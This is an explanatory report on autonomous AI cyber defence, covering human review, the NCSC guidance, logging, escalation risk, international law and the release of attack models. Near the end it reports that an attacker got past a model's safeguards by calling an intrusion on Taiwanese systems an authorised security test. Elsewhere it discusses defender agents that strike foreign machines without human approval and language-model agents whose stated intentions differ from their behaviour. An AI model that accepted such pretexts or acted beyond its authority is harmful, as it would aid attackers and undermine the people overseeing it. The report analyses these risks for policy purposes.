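1. An attacker gets a clear signal of success, because an exploit either works or does not. Defensive work often has no such signal.
2. A failed attack may simply achieve nothing, while a failed defensive action hits the live systems it was supposed to protect. A bad firewall rule, for example, can stop part of a business.
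3. The possible damage is large and success is hard to measure, so a person has to weigh each action and answer for it.

Chismon concludes that defenders cannot yet use AI in the way attackers can, and that organisations should not rely on autonomous defence at present.

The first step matches what happened in the training games, where designers struggled to express good defence as a single number. But some defensive tasks do have a clear test. The AI Cyber Challenge, for example, could check automatically whether a patch stopped a known attack. An attacker who needs to stay hidden also lacks a clear signal, because silence may mean that the defenders are watching. The second step is harder to answer. On the network of 37 machines, the best trained defender's own actions did more damage than the faster attacker did.

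If a person had to weigh every action, the nine-hour queue would return. Chismon's framework allows automation where the risk is low, and he suggests starting with tasks such as summarising threat reports for analysts. The NCSC's two positions are therefore compatible, since it wants autonomous defence eventually but does not think anyone has made it safe enough yet.

Under the stricter joint guidance, organisations should use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and expand the agents' access and independence in stages. Read literally, this rules out an agent that isolates servers at a power company. The guidance mainly concerns agents based on language models, which can misread instructions in ways that a policy trained in CybORG cannot. But its advice about limited access and gradual deployment applies equally to both kinds of agent.

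The guidance recommends that an agent stop in uncertain situations and pass the problem to a person, which suits cyber defence badly. Stopping is safe for an agent that processes invoices, but a defender that stops during an intrusion leaves the attacker free to continue. It needs a holding action, such as isolating the affected machine until someone responds.

Emergency shutdown poses a similar problem. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports advice that organisations should be able to "pull the plug" quickly on an agent that misbehaves. With a defender, someone must also decide beforehand whether the machines it has isolated stay isolated, and who or what takes over the defence. Otherwise, an intruder who could trigger the shutdown could easily leave the network undefended.

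### Changing the agent's priorities during an attack

People can also steer an agent without judging each action. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* tests an adjustable setting that changes a trained defender's priorities while it is running. The researchers added three servers to the CAGE Challenge 2 network, for logins, data and the website, but left them out of the defender's reward, so the trained defender ignored them.

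They then built a second policy that favours actions protecting a chosen property, such as the confidentiality of data. The defender draws its next action from a mixture of the two:

$$\pi(a \mid o) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{trained}}(a \mid o) + \alpha\,\pi_{\text{priority}}(a \mid o)$$

The operator sets $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. If the trained policy would restore the database server with probability 5% and the priority policy would do so with probability 45%, setting $\alpha$ to 0.5 makes the probability of restoring it 25%.

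The defender chose an action that served the new priority on nearly every step when $\alpha$ was 1, and on about half of the steps when $\alpha$ was 0.5. This is close to what the formula guarantees. It is more useful to know that the defender's score on its original task fell slowly at first as $\alpha$ rose, and then steeply. The best compromise was an $\alpha$ between about 0.65 and 0.79, depending on the attacker and the chosen property.

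The researchers also tried an automatic rule that gives the priority policy full control only while one of the three servers is under attack. It served the priority on about 52% of steps, hardly more than a fixed setting of 0.5 did. It reacts one step late because it can respond only after the damage is visible.

Retraining the defender with a bonus for the new priority worked better than the dial on the original network of 16 machines. The retrained defender served the priority on about 91% of steps and lost less of the original score. On the largest network, with 61 machines, it mostly went back to ignoring the three servers, while the dial still worked. Retraining also takes too long for an operator who needs a change during an attack.

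These tests show that the dial changes what the agent does in a simulator. Because no people took part, the tests don't show whether an operator under pressure would set it well.

### Do explanations help a reviewer?

A reviewer with five minutes needs to know why the agent proposed an action. In its survey of earlier work, *COHORT* (2026) describes reinforcement-learning agents as opaque and says that agents based on language models can explain their actions. This comparison is not an experimental result.

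Each kind of explanation has a weakness. For a learned policy, a program can switch off one alarm at a time and measure how the probability of each action changes. If the probability of restoring a server falls from 80% to 15% without a particular alarm, the reviewer knows that alarm mattered but still has to find out whether it was false. A language model can explain its action fluently, but the reason it gives may not be what produced the action. The joint guidance recommends automatic checks for differences between an agent's stated intentions and its behaviour.

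Experiments outside cybersecurity suggest that explanations can make people trust bad advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people judge product reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. The AI's advice improved people's results. Adding explanations did not improve the results further, but it made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

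Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that people relied less on wrong advice when the system made them think first, for example by asking for their own decision before showing its recommendation, but they liked these designs least. In network defence, such a design would also lengthen the review.

With a defender like the one in the worked example, a tired reviewer might have the opposite problem and start rejecting nearly everything, because 92% of the proposals are wrong. If the reviewer rejects half of the correct proposals, the organisation stops 4.5 of its 10 daily intrusions instead of 9. People would be more inclined to approve everything from a more accurate defender. An organisation could measure both tendencies by adding test proposals that it already knows are right or wrong to the queue.

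There is little direct evidence about people and learned defenders working together. On the 37-machine network, people recognised false alarms much better than the trained defenders did, which is good reason to expect human review to help. But these people worked in place of the agent and did not review its proposals. In the capture-the-flag matches between language-model agents, people sometimes had to redirect an agent, but the study did not measure how much this helped.

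### When security software causes the outage

Automated security software with no learning agent has already caused a worldwide outage. On 19 July 2024, the American company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Falcon, a program that watches for intrusions. Computers installed the update automatically, and Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows machines crashed. The outage affected airlines, hospitals and banks, among other organisations.

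The Falcon update did not match what the program was built to handle, and the program runs so deep in the operating system that its error crashed the whole machine. The case shows how much damage trusted software can do when it has deep access to many machines and acts on all of them at once. It is not evidence of how well a learned agent makes decisions, because Falcon did not decide to shut anything down.

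CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but machines that had already crashed often could not receive the correction. Staff had to start many of them in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand. If the company had sent the update to 1% of those machines first and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed. The same precaution would suit a new version of a defending agent, which could run on a few machines before the rest.

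Rollback can mean returning to an earlier version of the agent or reversing what the agent did. The joint guidance recommends keeping earlier versions so that people can return to one that behaved well, but this does not restore a disk the agent has wiped. To restore the disk, the organisation needs a copy made before the wipe and a way to reach the machine when its normal software has failed.

Responsibility is less clear when an agent does choose the action. Suppose it wipes a healthy payroll server. The supplier may have trained it badly, the organisation may have given it too much authority, and an analyst may have approved the action after five minutes' thought. Imperial College London's *The UK Cyber Growth Action Plan Brochure* raises the question of who would be accountable but does not answer it. CSET expects agents sometimes to miss attacks or overreact to imagined ones, and says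 fault may be hard to assign. It adds that ordinary security products and human teams raise similar questions, and saw no need for immediate regulation.

The joint guidance tells organisations to state in their policies who is legally accountable and who owns the risk. If they don't, requiring human approval may only shift the blame to an analyst who had no realistic chance of spotting the mistake.

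Investigators also need good logs. A useful record would include:

- the alarms the agent received and the version of the policy it was running
- the probability it gave to each action, and the random number that settled the choice
- the order it gave and the action the machine actually carried out
- the person or rule that authorised the action

If the log includes the random number used in a decision, investigators can replay that decision exactly. Orders and completed actions need separate entries because they can differ, as they did in CAGE Challenge 4. The joint guidance also says that agents should not be able to write to the logs, and warns that the records of language-model agents can grow so large that important events are hard to find.

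### What has happened since 2023

*Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023), the British edition of the CSET report, recommended larger simulations, shared testing facilities, more data sharing, competitions, secure long-term funding, and rules on what agents may do without approval. Progress since then has been uneven, and the report did not necessarily cause the developments below.

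Simulators and competitions have advanced most. CAGE Challenge 4 took place in 2024, and Hicks and colleagues have since published guidelines for building training environments and evaluating agents. Testing on realistic networks has improved more slowly and still involves only a few dozen machines.

The record on funding is mixed. The 2023 report called for assured support over at least five to ten years. Britain's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme ended in March 2025 after a four-year contract, according to Frazer-Nash's *ARCD newsletter Feb 2025* (2025). Before it closed, the defence laboratory behind it agreed to work with DARPA on similar projects. Cyber Shield may succeed the programme. In October 2026, *Introducing a new AI chapter in the NCSC research problem book* (Paul J and Brad A, 2026) announced that the NCSC had extended its list of open research problems to cover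 AI.

Rules for authorising agents have advanced in principle. The report recommended initial targets for capability and trustworthiness, matched to the risk of the decisions an agent may make. The 2026 guidance helps organisations sort those decisions, but it sets no standard for how well an agent must perform before it may act alone. An organisation that wanted to let an agent isolate servers would still have to choose its own limit on unnecessary shutdowns and design its own test.

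## Could autonomous defence escalate a conflict or strengthen attackers?

A defender that acts only on its own network is unlikely to start an international conflict. The risk is greater when the software is also allowed to act on other people's machines, because it could hit the wrong target and provoke retaliation. Autonomous defence could also strengthen attackers, since training a good defender may require a capable attacking program that someone could steal or reuse.

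### Where defence leaves the network

*Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations*, Stroppa's paper for NATO's cyber defence centre, distinguishes passive defence, which works only inside the defended system, from active defence, which reaches outside it. The best-known active measure is the hack-back, in which a victim breaks into the machine an attack came from to stop the attack or collect evidence.

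| Response | Whose machines it affects | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Block traffic from an outside address | The defender's own | Passive |
| Place a decoy | The defender's own | Passive, unless the decoy runs code on the intruder's machine |
| Trace an attack through the defender's own logs | None | Passive |
| Trace it by breaking into the machine that relayed it | Someone else's, perhaps an innocent owner's | Active |
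| Disable a remote server that controls malware | Someone else's | Active |
| Delete data on the attacker's network | The attacker's, if the defender has identified it correctly | Active |

Usage varies. Taddeo and Floridi, in *Regulate Artificial Intelligence To Avert Cyber Arms Race* (2018), count decoys as active defence.

The trained defenders in the CAGE games can act only on the network they protect. They cannot learn to strike back unless a designer adds an action for doing so to the simulator and decides how to reward it. However, Stroppa cites Mayhem, the winner of the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, as defensive software designed to exploit flaws in an opponent's systems.

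### The escalation argument

Taddeo and Floridi warned in 2018 that as states adopt more aggressive automated defences, their opponents will respond more fiercely, and that this cycle could end in a physical attack. They describe an arms race, which could take years. A faster version might unfold in minutes:

1. An intruder attacks a power company in country A through a hospital's server in country B. A's defensive software concludes that B is responsible.
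2. The software disables the hospital's server without asking anyone.
3. B's defensive software detects the damage and strikes back at A.
4. The two systems go on striking each other before officials in either country know how it began.

Attackers already hide where their attacks come from, which can lead defenders to blame the wrong party. According to Lee's *Dark models* (2026), the US Justice Department seized the web domains behind QTRouter, a relay service built by Chinese contractors, in August 2026. Traffic sent through a relay appears to come from the relay. AI agents add to the uncertainty. In July 2026, an attacker used up to eight of them to break into Taiwanese government systems. The Israeli company that described the attack could not determine which model the agents ran on, and Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed an intrusion without naming a source.

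Identifying the AI model used in an attack would not identify the attacker. In October 2026, an attack hit refrigeration systems in French supermarkets. *US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI* (Yin, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that France blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Three days later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the attack had involved a Chinese model, but offered no public technical evidence. Both statements could be true, in which case software that retaliated against the country where the model was made would have struck the wrong state.

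Even a small error rate matters when attacks are this frequent. Lee cites a count of 2.63 million intrusion attempts a day against Taiwan's government networks in 2025. If software struck back at one attempt in 10,000 and identified the culprit correctly 99% of the time, it would hit the wrong target two or three times a day.

An automatic strike on a third party's machines has only partial precedents. Taddeo and Floridi say that US strategy since 2012 has allowed human experts to break back into an attacker's system and delete data. Autonomous software has also operated inside a foreign network. Stuxnet, a worm discovered in an Iranian uranium enrichment plant in 2010, manipulated data there without live instructions from its creators, according to Liivoja and Väljataga (2021), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law*. But people had chosen that target in advance, and Liivoja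 and Väljataga described defensive software that finds its own targets abroad as still rather rare.

Taddeo and Floridi also argue that AI makes deterrence possible because software can neutralise the source of an attack without first working out who is behind it. This does not help if the source is a hijacked server. Disabling a hijacked hospital server, for example, would punish the hospital, while the attacker could move to another server.

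The idea that a second automatic system would reply is conjecture. It would require both governments to let software attack foreign networks, and each system to treat the other's response as a new attack. The closest precedent is the Cyber Grand Challenge, where a referee ran the machines' attacks in fixed rounds. Some officials expect real contests of this kind. China's intelligence chief, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 of a new phase of "fully automated attack and defense, and AI versus AI", according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). A government that expects such contests may feel pressure to automate its own responses.

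If the exchange began, people would probably be too slow to stop its first stages. Two systems that respond to each other within ten seconds could carry out 180 actions between them in the half hour it might take to reach a senior official. Officials would still control what happened next, since a physical attack would need a human decision unless the government had also automated its weapons.

States have so far been reluctant to call even damaging cyber operations armed attacks. Stroppa, writing in about 2023, found that no state or international organisation had yet done so. The NotPetya malware of 2017, which Taddeo and Floridi link to Russia, cost three large companies around $300 million each. Albania broke off diplomatic relations with Iran after an attack on its government systems in 2022.

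The escalation argument is weakest in assuming that two governments will let software decide whether to strike. Either government could also prevent the escalation by keeping its software off foreign machines.

### Could better defence calm a crisis?

A defender that quickly removes an intruder limits the damage, so leaders have less to retaliate for and more time to find out who was responsible. Effective defence also weakens the legal case for using force, because self-defence must be a last resort. Stroppa notes that a 2012 US presidential directive requires officials to consider passive defence and law enforcement before active measures.

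Evidence from Taiwan gives this view some support. Lee reports that officials and business people there discussed millions of daily intrusion attempts without real alarm. But the attempts were mainly espionage, so people may have been calm more because the attempts weren't destructive than because the defence was good. Lee criticises the government's response as slow.

Strong defences could escalate a conflict if they make a government less afraid of retaliation and therefore readier to attack. An unreliable autonomous defender could also shut down a power station's control system after a false alarm during a crisis, and leaders may mistake the outage for enemy sabotage. Good logs would help them find the real cause if they checked before responding. Nobody appears to have measured whether strong defences do more to calm conflicts or to provoke them.

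### What international law allows

A state that interferes with machines in another country may violate that country's sovereignty. Liivoja and Väljataga point out that an accidental breach is still a breach, so country A could not excuse its strike on the hospital by saying the software had misfired.

Stroppa examines four ways in which a state may respond outside an armed conflict:

| Response | When a state may use it | Must it know who is responsible? | Can software decide alone? |
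|---|---|---|---|
| Self-defence | Against an armed attack, when nothing short of force will work | Yes, though states disagree about attacks by private groups | No |
| Countermeasure | To make a state stop breaking international law or repair the harm | Yes | No |
| Plea of necessity | To protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger, when there is no other way | No | Probably not |
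| Retorsion | At any time, because the act is unfriendly but legal | No | Yes, with caution |

The last column gives Stroppa's judgement of the technology at the time. To be lawful, a hack-back would usually have to qualify as a countermeasure. A countermeasure must be proportionate, temporary and, as far as possible, reversible. On Stroppa's reading, even in an emergency the victim must first call on the responsible state to stop, which is hard to do when responding within seconds. A countermeasure that hits an innocent state is unlawful.

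The plea of necessity seems better suited to software because the victim need not know who is attacking. But the response must not seriously harm another state's essential interests, and disabling a hospital's server might do so. France also regards each decision to plead necessity as political.

Retorsion includes blocking another state's traffic, slowing an intruder down and watching it through a decoy. Stroppa suggests that software might also gain access to an attacker's network and leave people to decide whether to use that access. This seems riskier than the other examples, because the break-in could accidentally damage something and the other side could mistake it for preparation for an attack.

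Much of Stroppa's argument depends on the claim that nobody can encode human judgement in a program. Language models have weakened that claim, because they can read intelligence reports and weigh non-numerical evidence. But identifying an attacker still requires reliable evidence, some of which may not exist in digital form.

Liivoja and Väljataga ask whether people can obey the law while using autonomous software, since the law binds people and states. Operators could make some judgements beforehand, restrict where the software works or step in while it is running. They can comply far more easily with an agent confined to its owner's network than with one that enters other networks. Liivoja and Väljataga consider defensive software in adversary networks legally harder than most offensive tools, because a lawyer can study an attack planned for one target but not every situation the defensive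 software might meet. That software might also have to recognise whether a war had begun, since different rules would then apply.

Australia is nevertheless investing in AI-enabled autonomous cyber capabilities, according to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, which says that their use must be consistent with international law.

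Under the principle of due diligence, Country B should make reasonable efforts to stop harmful activity that it knows is coming from its territory, although states disagree about how far this principle binds them in cyberspace. Country A could therefore tell B about the hijacked server and ask for help. This is slower than disabling the server but avoids breaching B's sovereignty.

A private company has fewer options. Only states can take countermeasures, and laws such as Britain's Computer Misuse Act make unauthorised access a crime, with no general exception for victims who retaliate. A company can block the attack and pass its evidence to the authorities, who may be able to act through the courts, as the US Justice Department did against QTRouter.

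A government is responsible if its software strikes the wrong target. Liivoja and Väljataga treat the decision to use an autonomous system as a human one, and they question how far a state could claim an honest mistake if it knew the technology was unpredictable. Prosecuting an individual for a war crime is harder, because international criminal law depends on knowledge and intent, and the operator of an autonomous system is more likely to have been careless or reckless.

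Finding the people responsible may be harder still. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026), a paper from the research institute Carnegie Europe, describes Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. About 17,000 people controlled more than 1.5 million agent accounts, which made it difficult to trace an action to a person.

### What governments have agreed

In 2017, a UN expert group failed to agree on whether existing law on self-defence and state responsibility applied in cyberspace. The US said it should, while Cuba, Russia and China objected that this would militarise cyberspace. By March 2021, a UN working group had reaffirmed that international law applies, but had not settled how to apply it to a particular attack. According to Liivoja and Väljataga, participants in separate UN talks on autonomous weapons had carefully avoided the idea of an autonomous cyber weapon.

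Taddeo and Floridi proposed three steps. States would agree on which targets are off limits and what counts as a proportionate response. Allies would have to test their AI defences against each other before using them. An outside authority such as the UN Security Council would rule on violations. The third step has a weakness, because the US, Russia and China can each veto the Council's decisions.

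Talks between the US and China in 2026 touched on the subject but did not settle it. In September, Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a report that the US also planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of agents. Days later the two governments announced a channel for AI incidents. They also announced a dialogue on AI, which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) do not mention cyber operations.

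In November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After a mistaken strike, the channel could help one government tell the other that it was an accident, but it could not interrupt an exchange that takes place in seconds. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that it also depends on officials who are used to dealing with each other.

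After another summit that month, Bessent said that both presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work. The agreement's effect on cyber defence depends largely on whether a commander who approves a program's rules in advance counts as involved in each strike. It is also unclear whether the agreement covers intelligence agencies and their contractors.

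### Do strong defenders need strong attackers?

Lohn and colleagues listed this as an open question in 2023. They recommended tight controls on the spread of the technology and know-how, and research into limiting attacking agents without weakening the defenders.

Later experiments suggest that defenders need capable attackers at least for testing, since CardiffUni's winning defender held off scripted attackers but not one that learned. But a developer can find some weaknesses without training a new attacker, since the hand-written impact-focused attacker hurt H-MARL Expert about as much as Trident did.

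An attacking policy trained only in a simulator is far from a usable weapon, because it contains no exploit code and cannot read the output of a real network scan. To use it, a criminal would have to supply the attack tools and a program to translate between the policy and the network. Even moving to a similar simulator cut the success of one group of attacking agents by about half. No published test appears to show how much work it would take to adapt such a policy to a real target.

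Some projects have already partly linked a policy's actions to working attack tools. Each action in CAESAR matches a command in a commercial attack tool, which makes an attacking policy from CAESAR more dangerous than one from CybORG.

An attacking policy may also be especially useful against a particular defender. Meijer's attacker almost always took over the critical server when it faced the defender it had trained to beat. If a company sold the same defender to thousands of customers, an attacker trained against it would be worth stealing. The same concern applies to the red agents in Britain's planned Cyber Shield.

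Agents based on language models need no translation, because they can type commands and read the results. In the attack on Taiwan, they mapped 21 government systems in four days, compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The attacker built the system from two open-source agent frameworks and got past the model's safeguards by calling the attack an authorised security test. Lee also cites a Taiwanese security company's finding that state-affiliated Chinese groups more than doubled their volume of attacks after handing work to DeepSeek and other open models. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (November 2026) advises organisations on attacks made with agent frameworks like those used against Taiwan.

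Restricting simulator-trained attackers would therefore do little about the most immediate threat. The distinction between these attackers and that threat may not last, since Trident already uses reinforcement learning to train a language model that plans attacks in CAGE Challenge 4.

### Who gets the attacking tools?

Developers have taken very different approaches to release:

| Technology | Who can obtain it | Distance from a usable attack tool |
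|---|---|---|
| CybORG and its scripted attackers | Anyone, although the public version has no emulator | Large, because it contains no working exploits |
| Open-source agent frameworks and open models | Anyone | Small, as the attack on Taiwan showed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April to June 2026 | Organisations that Anthropic selected | Small, because it could find and exploit unknown flaws by itself |

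Open release lets outside researchers check results. Rice and colleagues could examine KEEP and H-MARL Expert only because their developers had published the code and trained networks. This benefit probably outweighs the risk for simulator agents. The case for release is weaker for a model that can attack real systems, because nobody can recall a public copy and the developer cannot see how people use it on their own machines.

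Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026. It first gave access to companies that maintain critical software, and in June added 150 organisations in fifteen countries. Csernatoni and Pawlak call the reasoning "defenders-first", meaning that defenders should have time to find and fix flaws before others gain the same ability. The approach works only if the organisations with access fix the flaws quickly and their customers install the fixes. It leaves most defenders without access, and the head start ends when a comparable model becomes public.

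Governments can change these arrangements abruptly. When Csernatoni and Pawlak wrote in early July 2026, a US export-control directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In practice, this disabled the models for every customer. An organisation whose defence relied on either model would have needed a replacement at once. Csernatoni and Pawlak argue that Europe should depend less on American models.

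Taddeo and Floridi's plan for allies to test their defences against each other would make it harder to keep attacking programs under tight control, because a program could leak from any country that receives a copy. One country could instead host the tests, keeping the program on its own test network and letting allies connect their defenders to it. The allies would learn how their defenders fail without receiving the program, but the host would also learn about those weaknesses.
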